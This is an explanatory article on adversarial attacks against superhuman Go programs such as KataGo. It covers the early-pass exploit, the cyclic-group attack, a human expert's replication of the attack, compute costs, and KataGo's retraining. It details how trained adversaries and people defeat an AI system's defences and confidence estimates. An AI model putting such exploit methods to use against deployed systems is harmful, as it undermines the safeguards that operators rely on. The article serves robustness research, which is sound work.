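Against Latest with 8 visits a move, the adversary's win rate with A-MCTS-S fell to 15.3%, and giving the adversary more visits didn't help. With A-MCTS-R it still won 87.8% of games, so the weakness remained at 8 visits, and A-MCTS-S had failed largely because it mispredicted KataGo's replies. When KataGo had 16 visits, A-MCTS-R won only 8% of games. With 32 or more, KataGo was effectively immune to both variants.

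Earlier versions of the paper claimed more. Wang, Gleave and colleagues wrote two workshop abstracts titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. The one for a 2022 workshop on deep reinforcement learning reports that the attack won over 80% of games against KataGo using enough search to be "near-superhuman". The one for a workshop on machine learning safety gives the figure as over 50%. Both attribute the wins to KataGo ending the game too early.

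Wu objected on Reddit to the description of KataGo at 64 visits as "near-superhuman". Wu argued that if 64 visits are barely enough for superhuman play in normal positions, there is no reason to expect them to be enough in very strange ones. Wu added that serious matches use millions or tens of millions of visits a move. This is a fair point about how people use KataGo, but in making it Wu also conceded that a rating from normal games doesn't carry over to unusual positions.

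Wu also had trouble reproducing the result. According to a commenter in a LessWrong thread with the same title as the abstracts, Wu found that the network would pass when it played without search, but even a tiny amount of search stopped it from passing in the positions from the published games. The commenter listed three possible explanations: a change in KataGo's behaviour, a fault in the researchers' modifications, or an existing bug in the code that runs KataGo against itself. Wu reportedly thought such a bug was quite plausible.

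The 2023 paper's figures for the pass attack are much closer to Wu's finding than to the claims in the abstracts. The attack still won 87.8% of games against 8 visits of search, however, so a very small search was not always enough to stop it. By then, "Superhuman" had replaced "Professional-Level" in the paper's title. Its main result comes from the cyclic attack, which doesn't depend on passing.

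### The dispute over the scoring rules

Many Go players who looked at the games thought KataGo had won. The loose stones were obviously dead, and two human players would have agreed to remove them. If the opponent had disagreed, play would have resumed and KataGo would have captured the stones. On this view, KataGo was right to pass, and the researchers scored the games by rules it wasn't playing by.

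KataGo's training rules differ slightly from the bare Tromp–Taylor rules. They remove stones inside the opponent's pass-alive territory before counting, and some critics assumed that this exception covered the adversary's loose stones. A group is pass-alive if the opponent could never capture it, even if its owner passed every turn. The corner group with two separate eyes in the first section is an example. Territory is pass-alive only if pass-alive groups surround it and it is too cramped for the opponent to live inside.

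KataGo's territory in the disputed games did not meet this standard, because the adversary could eventually have captured the stones enclosing it if KataGo had kept passing. The exception therefore didn't apply, and the loose stones stayed on the board. Wang and colleagues used KataGo's own scoring method, which included the same exception, so KataGo lost under rules that had been part of its training.

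Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the critics on Reddit, first argued that the attack exploited the researchers' interpretation of the rules more than it exploited KataGo. After Gleave explained the definition of pass-alive, Pelrine agreed that something more was going on and suggested that KataGo couldn't evaluate pass-alive territory properly. Pelrine later joined the project as its Go expert. A Go player who had made a similar objection in the LessWrong thread also withdrew it after checking the definition.

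Some people suspected instead that KataGo had learned or been set to pass early as a courtesy to human opponents. KataGo does have such a setting, but the researchers had turned it off. The network also receives the rules in force as an input, so it had the information it needed to adapt its play to the scoring. Its training mixed many rule sets, and Wu estimated that the exact rules of the test made up a few per cent of the data, or 10% to 20% counting variants whose differences don't affect passing. No other rule set was more common.

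KataGo lost under rules that its developers had trained it on and that the researchers had configured it to use, so the objection that it was playing a different game fails.

A commenter on LessWrong made a more careful objection. KataGo's training could in principle have taught it to avoid these passes, but the positions may have been too rare for it to have much chance to learn. The network suggests moves to a search, which catches this mistake almost at once. Training the network to recognise such positions would use some of its capacity, or make it slower to pass and more annoying to play against, with no benefit in realistic games.

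This objection is persuasive about how much the pass attack matters in practice. Gleave acknowledged on Reddit that testing the network alone is not a fair test of a system designed to search, but pointed out that some bots play without search on public servers and regularly beat strong players. Gleave also argued that if the network is consistently wrong about some kind of position, overcoming the error might take a lot of search. The pass attack did not support that argument, since 32 visits were enough to stop it.

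Other critics said the result was already known in theory, because textbooks on multi-agent systems explain that self-play can produce exploitable players. The researchers replied that most of the machine learning experts they consulted beforehand had expected the attack to fail.

### Forbidding the pass

In the Reddit discussion, Wu asked whether training KataGo on these positions would make it broadly robust or only teach it a narrow defence that a slightly updated adversary could get around. To defend against the pass attack, Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule to KataGo's code instead of retraining the network.

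After the search finishes, the rule sets the probability of passing to zero unless KataGo has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. The rule also forbids moves inside that territory. Otherwise, a program that had to keep playing could fill in its own eyes and lose safe groups. Games against the defended program usually continue until pass-alive groups and territory cover the whole board, when the software ends them automatically.

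The original adversary lost all 1,600 games it played against the defended Latest without search, which confirmed that it had been winning because of the early pass. The defence inconveniences ordinary users, because it makes KataGo keep playing long after a game is decided. It also relies on hand-written knowledge of Go, since the code has to calculate which areas are pass-alive.

The rule created a new weakness in seki, where whoever plays first loses stones. The right move is often to pass, but the rule usually stops the defended KataGo from passing.

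Wang and colleagues give an example in which KataGo plays Black and is ahead. A seki in the bottom left corner has two empty points, and if either player fills one, the other fills the second and captures. Neither side can capture anything else unless the other blunders. With 128 visits, the ordinary KataGo passes and goes on to win by 8.5 points. The defended version has to move, so it plays on one of the two points. White then captures the black stones, takes the whole corner and wins by 25.5 points.

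The researchers discovered this flaw by training an adversary that started from the weights of an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random ones. It learned to set up similar sekis repeatedly and beat the defended KataGo with them, but lost to the ordinary version, which could pass.

FAR AI explains that the defence was meant to make the adversary learn a more interesting attack than the pass trick. When Wang and colleagues trained an adversary from random weights against the defended program, it found the cyclic attack, which also beat KataGo without the defence.

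## Winter 2022–2023: the cyclic attack and the limits of deeper search

In an abstract dated January 2023, Wang and colleagues reported a new adversary that won more than 77% of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. In the final paper, a stronger version, trained against KataGo with deeper search, won more than 97%. The adversary wins by capturing a cyclic group, a connected group whose stones form a closed ring around other stones. Such rings are rare in ordinary games, and the researchers learned that Go programs had trouble with them only after training the adversary.

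### One game from start to finish

The team's Go expert annotated a game in which the adversary, playing White, beat KataGo at 1,600 visits a move. KataGo was using the rule against early passing.

The adversary opened badly. Before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, and the annotator agrees that a strong human would have had a large advantage. On move 20 the adversary began to build a small square group of four stones in one quarter of the board. By any normal judgment these stones were dead. Elsewhere it played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and left the centre to KataGo. The annotator suspects that this helped the adversary later, because KataGo tends to leave moves unanswered in areas where it is already strong.

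The adversary's dead white stones were bait. KataGo's black stones around them joined into a large ring in the top left, cut off from the rest of its position. From move 74 the adversary began to use the bait in an encirclement, and over more than a hundred moves it surrounded the ring from outside.

KataGo could still have saved the ring on move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin. It played on the wrong point, and after that the ring could not escape. The game lasted another 109 moves, but KataGo had no chance to make up the loss.

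Wang and colleagues say that any human of KataGo's normal strength would easily have found a saving move, and that someone who had played for a few months or less might have too. The simplest defence is to capture the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, recommend this defence against later versions of the attack, and call it trivial because the inside stones have few liberties and cannot gain more. The ring's owner can also capture some of the surrounding stones or connect the ring to another group.

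The danger comes from waiting too long. In a simplified capturing race, suppose that Black needs four moves to capture the stones inside, White needs $n$ moves to capture the ring, and the two groups share no liberties. If it is Black's turn, Black can win the race as long as $n$ is at least four. When $n$ is four, Black must start capturing immediately. If Black plays elsewhere, White moves first and captures the ring seven moves after the mistake. In general, if Black needs $k$ moves, White captures the ring $2k-1$ moves after Black's last chance to prevent it. A player can avoid having to count these moves by capturing the inside stones early.

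The adversary plays so poorly that it sometimes fails to finish the attack. In a sample of ten games that it lost, it always got as far as a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but it let KataGo escape. In some of these cases, it failed to predict KataGo's defence because it was modelling KataGo without search. In the other six games, KataGo broke through the encirclement. It may not have been responding to the danger, since the moves it used also made sense as ordinary ways to wrap up a won game.

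KataGo loses by a wide margin when the adversary captures its ring. If the attack fails, the adversary loses heavily, because it has given up most of the board to set up the capture. In the sample games FAR AI published against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary won by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost twice, by 155.5 and 231.5.

The adversary usually loses to people. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, gives two games in which Tony Wang, a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The researchers also put it on the KGS server for a month. It played over 2,300 games there and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. In these games it predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which put it at some disadvantage. But Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, since the adversary transfers poorly even between versions of KataGo.

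### How training arrived at the ring

The adversary did not build rings at first. To see how its play changed, the Go expert looked at five games against each of four victims about every tenth of the 545-million-step training run.

At first, the adversary did well only against checkpoint 39, the small early network that began its curriculum. It won by capturing groups whose liberties the victim had misjudged, but the expert could not find a consistent plan behind the captures.

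By about 220 million steps, the adversary was regularly beating Latest without search, and a pattern had appeared in its play. It lured KataGo into building one very large group with few liberties, then surrounded the group with kos and single stones that KataGo could have captured on its next move. KataGo would then often fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep two parts of it connected, and the adversary would capture the whole group. The group was sometimes a ring, but more often not. This version of the attack almost never worked against Latest at 4,096 visits.

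As the adversary improved against Latest, its results against checkpoint 39 got worse, although checkpoint 39 is much weaker. The expert attributes this to the many needless defensive moves checkpoint 39 makes when it is far ahead. It captures loose stones even when other moves are worth more, and some of those captures happen to save the big group. Human beginners do much the same, because they can't tell when a defence is necessary. A stronger player skips these moves because they normally waste points, and so loses the protection they sometimes give.

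From about 270 million training steps, the adversary relied mostly on rings, but it still struggled against opponents that used search until it had trained for nearly 500 million steps. The expert thinks its traps were too shallow before then. In the successful attacks on Latest at 4,096 visits, the victim's last chance to avoid the capture came at least three moves before it, and many of the earlier traps were shorter than that. Towards the end of training, the adversary began to build rings with longer delays and to win consistently against deeper search.

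### Win rates against stronger and stronger search

The finished adversary used 600 visits a move in all the matches below.

| Victim | Victim's visits a move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest with the passing rule | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Latest | 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| Latest with the passing rule | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Latest | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
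| Latest | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Latest | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The adversary trained only against victims with the passing rule, so it might have been exploiting odd behaviour that the rule caused. Its results against ordinary Latest are at least as good, which excludes that explanation. The rule also weakens KataGo only slightly in normal play. The version with the rule won 461 of 1,000 games against the version without it when both used 2,048 visits.

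Strange play alone doesn't explain the attack's success. Wang and colleagues also tried their simple scripts against the version of KataGo with the passing rule, and none worked well even when KataGo didn't search, though one that mirrored KataGo's moves won very occasionally. The ring also needs room, and the adversary won with it only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger.

The last row of the table is relevant to Wu's objection to the pass attack, that serious matches use millions or tens of millions of visits a move. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as much search in its games against professionals.

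These two deep-search results are less precise than the others. With 50 games, the 95% confidence interval for the 72% figure runs from about 58% to 84%, so the drop from 82% could be chance. To finish the games fast enough, the researchers also split KataGo's search across 10 parallel threads at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million. Splitting a search weakens play for the same number of visits, so the ten-million-visit KataGo was weaker than its visit count suggests.

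The adversary's win rate clearly fell as KataGo searched more, but much less than an ordinary opponent's would have. In normal games, going from 1,600 visits to 80,000 adds about 834 Elo points to KataGo's strength. If gains continued at that rate, going from 4,096 visits to a million would add nearly 1,200 points and cut an ordinary opponent's win rate from 97.3% to about 4%. At a million visits, the adversary still won 82% of its games. Gains from search may well shrink at such depths, which would narrow the gap, but hardly enough to close it.

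The 82% may also understate the weakness. In a set of 50 games at a million visits, the adversary lost nine, but in five of those it had trapped a ring and was winning before it made a mistake. With A-MCTS-R, which simulates KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions. Ten simulated visits were enough in two of them, and the hardest needed 100,000. Winning all five games would have raised its score to 46 out of 50, or 92%.

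More search of the usual kind did not help the adversary. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and more than 600 may have made it slightly worse.

### What the attack cost

Training took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, about 109 times as much as the pass attack. The first 227 million steps, enough to beat Latest without search, took only 164 GPU-days. Most of the remaining compute went to running KataGo's search in the later stages of the curriculum. The whole run used about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had trained on.

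Tseng and colleagues report that the adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. After 750 GPU-days of training, it won 64.6% of games against the defended Latest at 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 it won 94%. The remaining thousand or so GPU-days raised that to only 95.7%.

Wang and colleagues put the total compute for the attack at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, while Tseng and colleagues put it at 10%. Both papers use the same figure for the attack but different estimates for KataGo, whose training compute nobody measured directly because volunteers did the later training.

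Both estimates start from an earlier training run, which is known to have used 6,730 GPU-days for 1,229 million training samples. The volunteers' run added another 1,669 million samples before Latest. The first paper's minimum of 15,881 GPU-days assumes that the new samples took as much compute on average as the old ones, or about 5.5 GPU-days per million. According to the paper, each new sample probably took more, because the volunteers' run used larger networks and more search.

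The second paper tried to account for both differences. It took its cost per sample from the last 118.5 days of the earlier run, when the networks were already large, which gives about 7.16 GPU-days per million. It then added a rough 25% for the deeper search:

$$6{,}730 + 1{,}669 \times 7.16 \times 1.25 \approx 21{,}700$$

Dividing 2,223 by the first total gives 14%, and by the second about 10%. The lower percentage is probably closer, though the 25% allowance is crude. By the same calculation, training the version that already won 94% of its games had taken between 5% and 8% of the compute used to train KataGo.

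### Does more search cure the weakness?

KataGo's better results at higher visits do not prove that it judges rings better when it searches more. As KataGo searches more, the adversary predicts KataGo's moves less accurately, and KataGo's play differs more from the play the adversary trained against. Deeper search might also lead KataGo to form fewer rings without making it any better at recognising when one is in danger.

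To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues had KataGo search longer in positions from games it had lost. The Go expert chose ten positions from games that KataGo played at 1,600 visits, each the last point in its game at which KataGo could still have won. The opponent was an older version of the adversary, trained against victims with at most 256 visits. KataGo then searched each position at five higher visit counts, and the researchers recorded its top-ranked move. Some moves were inconclusive, usually threats that delayed the decision without changing the outcome.

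| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 (original game) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

So more search does improve KataGo's judgment of these positions, though not at every step. In one position, KataGo found the winning move at 50,000 visits, switched to an inconclusive one at 100,000 and returned to a winning one at 250,000. But at 500,000 visits, a practical amount of search for an important game, KataGo solved eight of the ten positions.

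The finished adversary produced positions that were much harder for KataGo. The researchers took five random games that the adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits, found the last position in each where KataGo could still win, and gave it a billion visits. That is around a hundred times what programs typically use in computer tournaments, but KataGo still chose a losing move in all five positions.

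Training against deeper search had taught the adversary to set traps further ahead. In 25 of the older adversary's wins, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. In 25 wins by the finished adversary against KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.014$). Six of the older wins had a gap of only three moves, while the finished adversary's shortest gap was five. When the researchers tested those six short traps separately, 500,000 visits were enough to solve five of them, and the sixth needed between 1 million and 2.5 million.

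Looking two moves further ahead can greatly enlarge a search. If a program considered just five candidate moves at each turn, there would be 78,125 possible sequences of seven moves and almost two million of nine. KataGo is much more selective, but it relies on the network that misjudges the ring to choose which moves to explore. Until a line of play reaches the capture, the network evaluates the ring as safe, so the search is unlikely to continue down that line. Tseng and colleagues add that the decisive mistake in a cyclic attack can come almost any number of moves before the loss, so an attacker can lengthen the trap.

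The billion-visit result covers only five positions, all from games in which KataGo had already gone wrong at a million visits. A player that used a billion visits throughout might have rescued its ring earlier or never formed it, so the test doesn't show how often such a player would lose. The ten-position study has the opposite bias, in favour of deep search, because its traps came from an adversary that had never trained against deep search.

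The two tests support using more search as a partial defence. It may work quite well against a fixed, shallow attack, but it offers much less protection against an attacker who can train against the deeper search. The finished adversary had never trained against a victim using more than 131,072 visits, yet it reached positions that KataGo could not solve with over 7,000 times as many. KataGo would play perfectly with unlimited search, but Wang and colleagues see no realistic prospect of fixing the weakness this way without revolutionary progress in hardware.

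### No warning from KataGo's own estimates

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning gives no useful warning of the cyclic attack. In games it loses to the attack, the estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. By then it is usually too late to save the ring, since even in the short traps the last chance to do so passes three moves before the capture.

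Wang and colleagues measured the error with the $\log(1/q)$ penalty used in KataGo's training, where $q$ is the probability given to the actual result. A player who loses has a penalty of 0.69 after calling the game even and 4.6 after claiming a 99% chance of winning. In the games that KataGo lost at 4,096 visits, its average penalty was well above its self-play level for most of the game. It fell close to that level only 40 to 50 moves before the end, and play can continue long after the ring is lost.

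In some games the estimate swings wildly before it settles. In one game that the researchers chose at random, it jumped up and down between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, before settling on a certain loss for KataGo.

These errors undermine an obvious safeguard, which is to have KataGo search longer, or ask a person for help, whenever its estimated chance of winning drops below some threshold. In a typical cyclic attack, the estimate would not drop below the threshold until the ring could no longer be saved. False confidence also makes search less useful. If KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% whether or not it defends the ring, that estimate gives it almost no basis for choosing the defensive move.

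The adversary's much smaller network did better, with estimates of the same games that changed more gradually and were less confident. But it had learned from about a million games against KataGo, many of them ending in captures like this one, so nobody could have used it to warn of the attack before the attack was known.

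## 2023: a human expert repeats the attack, and other programs prove vulnerable

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, showed that a person could use the cyclic attack. He studied the adversary's game records, then played the attack against several programs without computer help. The adversary's win rates alone had not shown this, because the trained network might have been winning through exact sequences of moves that nobody could learn from its games.

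### Pelrine's games

His main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that had no connection with the team. It was the strongest program then available on the KGS server. Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against it. According to *Human games*, he also captured the ring in the other game, but JBXKata005 had enough points elsewhere to win.

He then gave JBXKata005 a head start of 3, 5 and finally 9 stones, and won every time. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with a nine-stone head start would win virtually every game against any person or program.

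Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source program, when each used 100,000 visits a move. KataGo was running a new network that Wu had trained for a tournament, and the team expected it to be at least as strong as Latest. In a longer series against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, he won six games out of nine.

Wang and colleagues describe his method in four parts:

1. Set up a small group and let the program surround it, or lure it into doing so. The surrounding stones become the ring.
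2. Surround the ring from outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the program sees the danger and defends.
4. While doing all this, hold enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring will win the game.

The one loss to JBXKata005 came from the fourth part. In the game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the position so that KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and by move 210 KataGo could no longer save the ring and resigned.

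The encirclement doesn't have to be tight. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had numerous defects at move 141, and JBXKata005 could easily have made its group safe or captured key stones, but it did neither. Against Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, he turned down a safe connecting move to start the encirclement sooner, and Leela Zero missed its chance to capture one of the surrounding groups.

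*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a February 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, gives similar instructions with some practical advice. It advises the attacker to start the capturing race even if a count of liberties suggests it may be lost, because the program usually plays elsewhere. It also recommends an inner group with just enough space to live, although dead stones can also work. A living group makes the attack harder to stop because the ring's owner can't escape by capturing it.

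People had beaten strong programs by replaying the key moves from games those programs had lost. Tony Wang wrote in a comment on the post that, to the team's knowledge, the cyclic attack was the first exploit that didn't repeat a specific sequence of moves and consistently beat top programs that used substantial search.

### How good a player does it take?

In February 2023, the Financial Times reported Pelrine's wins, and other outlets followed. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* puts him one level below the top amateur rank. The LessWrong post uses an American ratings database to place him at 6 dan amateur when he was active, and compares that to an international master in chess. Amateur ranks count down from high kyu numbers for beginners to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan.

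Much of the coverage emphasized that Pelrine was a weaker player than those whom programs had already beaten. In *David beats Go-liath*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stressed that Pelrine was not even a professional, let alone a world champion. Vice concluded that AI players were less sophisticated than people had been led to think.

Accounts differed on how much skill the trick required. Vice wrote that even intermediate players could exploit the blind spot. Pelrine called it "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. According to the LessWrong post, its readers probably couldn't do it themselves, because the recipe requires good basic Go skills. A single second-hand report gives Vice's view a little support. In a Go forum thread that RobertJasiek titled *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*,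 another player mentioned that someone ranked 5 kyu, about ten ranks below Pelrine, had reported a successful attempt two months earlier. Pelrine's own record is much better documented.

The headlines could mislead in two ways. Pelrine got the "help from a bot" before the games, by studying the adversary's play. The amateur who beat KataGo and the novice who beat the adversary were also different people.

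Pelrine, a Go expert, used the attack against KataGo. Tony Wang, a novice, beat the adversary by playing ordinary Go. Its rank of around 17 kyu on KGS also suggests that beating it takes no special strategy. The earlier pass adversary was even weaker against a person, and Wang beat it by 253.5 and 314.5 points.

Pelrine ranks more than twenty steps above the adversary, so he could combine the attack with sound play on the rest of the board. This helps explain how he won even after giving his opponent a nine-stone handicap.

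### Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other programs

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the adversary could beat programs it had never trained against. They gave Leela Zero up to 40,000 visits a move and ran ELF OpenGo at the 80,000 playouts a move that an earlier version had used to beat top professionals. At these settings, each program won most of its games against Latest at 128 visits, so the team considered both superhuman.

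The adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are imprecise because the wins were so few, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 3% to 12% and 1% to 8%, respectively.

Tony Wang argued that a win rate of 3.5% was clear evidence of a flaw. A player who beat the world's top-ranked human that often would be rated about 580 points lower, but still among the best 250 players in the world. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are stronger than any human, so by the same arithmetic the adversary should be at least a top professional, yet it loses to a novice. Wang added that the adversary won its games with the cyclic attack, so they were not lucky wins by ordinary play.

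The adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so its predictions were repeatedly wrong. Tony Wang said that modelling the opponents properly would have taken a lot of extra programming and might not have helped.

A Go player commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* offered another explanation, that the adversary had memorised particular sequences for setting up the ring and that these carried over poorly to other programs. Pelrine's six wins in nine games against Leela Zero fit this explanation, because a person who understands the idea can adapt it. The comparison is loose, since Leela Zero searched only about a tenth as much in those games, but Pelrine also beat it at 100,000 visits.

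In the forum thread, Wu recalled testing Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and probably MiniGo, another open-source program, in about 2020 or 2021, when someone first noticed the problem with cyclic groups. All of them misjudged the test positions in the same way as KataGo. Wu, who developed KataGo, therefore knew about the misjudgment a year or more before anyone was known to have won games with it. The adversary added a way to steer a game from an empty board into such a position.

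The evidence for the remaining programs is more uneven.

| Program | Adversary without retraining | Attack by a human | Misjudged test positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 8 wins in 132 | Pelrine: 6 wins in 9 at 4,096 visits, and a win at 100,000 | Yes |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 wins in 142 | Independent replication, no win rate | Yes |
| FineArt | No result | Independent replication, no win rate | Yes |
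| Sai | No result | Independent replication, no win rate | No result |
| Golaxy | No result | General statement only | Yes |
| MiniGo | No result | No result | Probably |

In his comment on the LessWrong post, Tony Wang pointed to a video on the Chinese site Bilibili in which two strong Chinese programs, FineArt and Golaxy, misjudge cyclic positions. He cautioned that a program can misjudge a prepared position and still be hard to lead into one. At the time, the team was trying to get access to FineArt to test it.

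In their final paper, Wang and colleagues list FineArt and Sai among the programs that other people had beaten with the cyclic attack. They do not give the number of games or the search settings for either program, so the wins show that the attack can work against both but not how reliably.

The evidence is weakest for Golaxy, which is not on the paper's list of replications. FAR AI's *Vision transformer*, a later page on the project's website, includes it among the programs vulnerable to cyclic attacks, but the specific evidence is still the misjudged positions in the video.

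Even with these gaps, the results make the attack a more practical threat. Training the adversary required gray-box access to KataGo and about a million games, but Pelrine beat Leela Zero without either. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could develop an exploit on an open-source system and then use it on a similar system whose network only the company that owns it can run.

### Are these programs "superhuman"?

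The LessWrong post argues that Go programs are not superhuman, because strong human players can beat the strongest of them. Its title first called Go "unsolved", but readers objected that game theorists call a game solved only when they know its result under perfect play. The author thought the word caused no confusion in practice, but changed the title because readers' votes favoured the objection.

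One commenter had also called the original title and framing misleading, because Pelrine used a strategy that a computer had found with a large amount of computation. On this view, one machine beat another through a human player.

The post's author replied with a comparison to chess. Someone preparing to play Magnus Carlsen, long the world's top-rated player, would study his games with a computer. If the computer found a refutation of one of his favourite openings and the challenger won with it, people would say that the challenger had beaten Carlsen. They would say the same if the idea came from a friend or a book. Players win by knowing things that their opponents don't, and a win counts wherever they learned them.

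The commenter was not fully persuaded, and said that if a challenger could query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times and train a program against it, it would be "pretty borderline" whether the challenger had really beaten him. The author replied that nobody can memorise a vast tree of winning lines, so whatever the computer finds has to be simple enough for a person to learn and apply in new positions. The author added that people call such things tactics or strategies when a human trainer teaches them.

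The author's reply is convincing about Pelrine, because he had to adapt the attack to different programs, settings and handicaps. It also applies to anyone who has since learned the method from written instructions without ever using the adversary. But the commenter's point about discovery still holds, since no one is known to have found the attack without help in three years of playing KataGo.

Carlsen surely has flaws, but the author expects that only another elite player could exploit them. The cyclic adversary, however, beats KataGo while playing at a beginner's level.

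Other objections in the discussion were easier to answer. A newcomer to Go asked whether Pelrine had faced a weakened KataGo, since he had beaten it at 100,000 visits and the adversary had beaten it at 10 million. But KataGo needs far fewer than 100,000 visits to be superhuman in normal play. The commenter who objected to the framing had also suggested that the flaw was specific to one program, but withdrew the suggestion after reading Tony Wang's evidence from Leela Zero and the other programs.

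Wang and colleagues kept "superhuman" in their title, and they use it for programs that are stronger than the best people in normal play. KataGo clearly meets that definition. The post's author uses the word for a program that strong human players can't beat, and in early 2023 KataGo did not qualify. Anyone who reads that a program is superhuman could easily assume that strong players can't beat it, when the evidence shows only that it is stronger in normal play. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* took a middle position, that such superiority is real but can be fragile.

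Go players mostly kept the first meaning of "superhuman". In 2026, after Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo, the game designer Frank Lantz interviewed Nate Morse, a Go teacher and streamer, in *Go Lives*. Morse called KataGo "100% superhuman" and said that FineArt wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals even when it gives them two extra stones. Pelrine had played JBXKata005 after giving it nine extra stones.

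*'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) credits Shin with the first win over KataGo in an official game. He had a two-stone head start. Morse said Shin did not use the cyclic attack, and thought it would have been "lame" for him to try, because anyone could do that and spectators wanted to see him play KataGo for real.

Morse also estimated that KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, provided the perfect player does not know in advance what KataGo will get wrong. That knowledge is an attacker's whole advantage, so the estimate is compatible with Pelrine's nine-stone win.

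Morse accepted that KataGo has other exploitable weaknesses, many of them harder for people to understand than the ring. He considered hunting for them "kind of rude" and rather pointless, since the developers can train KataGo on whatever positions it misjudges. He said that the obvious versions of the cyclic attack no longer work. In March 2024, however, according to FAR AI, Pelrine used the attack to beat a retrained KataGo network that was playing without search.

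## December 2022 onward: retraining KataGo on cyclic positions

Wu, KataGo's developer, began adding cyclic positions to the program's self-play training in December 2022 to repair the weakness, before newspapers reported Pelrine's wins. Over the next year and a half, researchers attacked three of the retrained networks, released in May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024. Retraining stopped nearly every attack that Wu targeted, but each time the researchers trained a new adversary that beat the network.

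### Starting games in the middle of an attack

Ordinary self-play rarely produced attacks on rings, so Wu started a few of the games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, a method called positional adversarial training.

Self-play continues as normal from the starting position. If the ring is a few moves from capture, the attacking side's search can find those moves, so that side captures the ring. The training data then contains a loss from a position that the network had rated as almost certainly won. Training on that game lowers the value output's estimate for such positions and raises the probability that the policy output gives to the moves the search found. The next network's estimate drops slightly earlier, so its search can find the capture from further back.

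Tseng and colleagues note that this takes fewer games than playing against the adversary, but someone who knows Go has to write the positions. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from them. Go players online kept finding other cyclic positions that KataGo misjudged, and as these went into the collection, the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

The cyclic training used a small number of games. KataGo's training site records about 51 training samples per game, and 266 million samples separate the last network without this training from the May 2023 network, which works out to roughly 5.3 million games. The cyclic share, between 0.08% and 0.3%, would be 4,000 to 16,000 games, compared with about a million for the original cyclic adversary.

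The share was probably kept low because each game that starts with a ring replaces one that could have taught the network about positions its users will meet. Wu was willing to choose starting positions, and about 14% of KataGo's self-play games begin from special ones, including the Flying Dagger openings. In their 2024 experiment, which ran nine rounds of attack and retraining, Tseng and colleagues used a much larger share of games against adversaries. They explain that they were more willing than Wu to give up some ordinary playing strength. A small share might also have been enough if the network only had to evaluate rings roughly and search could correct the remaining errors.

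### The May 2023 network

In this first repair, KataGo needed several hundred million more training steps before the original adversary's win rate fell sharply. *Early adversarial training*, a page on FAR AI's website, reports that the May 2023 network, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games, and the adversary won the other 5.9%. The same adversary had won all 1,000 of its games against Latest, also playing without search. Tseng and colleagues tested later networks with search and describe the retrained program as never losing to this adversary.

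The adversary in those games had not been trained against the repaired network. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned it by continuing its training against the May 2023 network. This adaptive attack took another 168 million steps and 1,155 V100 GPU-days. The fine-tuned adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move. It still captured a ring, but now built it in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

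At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40 games. The sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 33%, but even 33% is far below the 82% that the original adversary scored against Latest at a million visits. The retraining had therefore made KataGo harder to beat, even for an attacker who could adapt to it.

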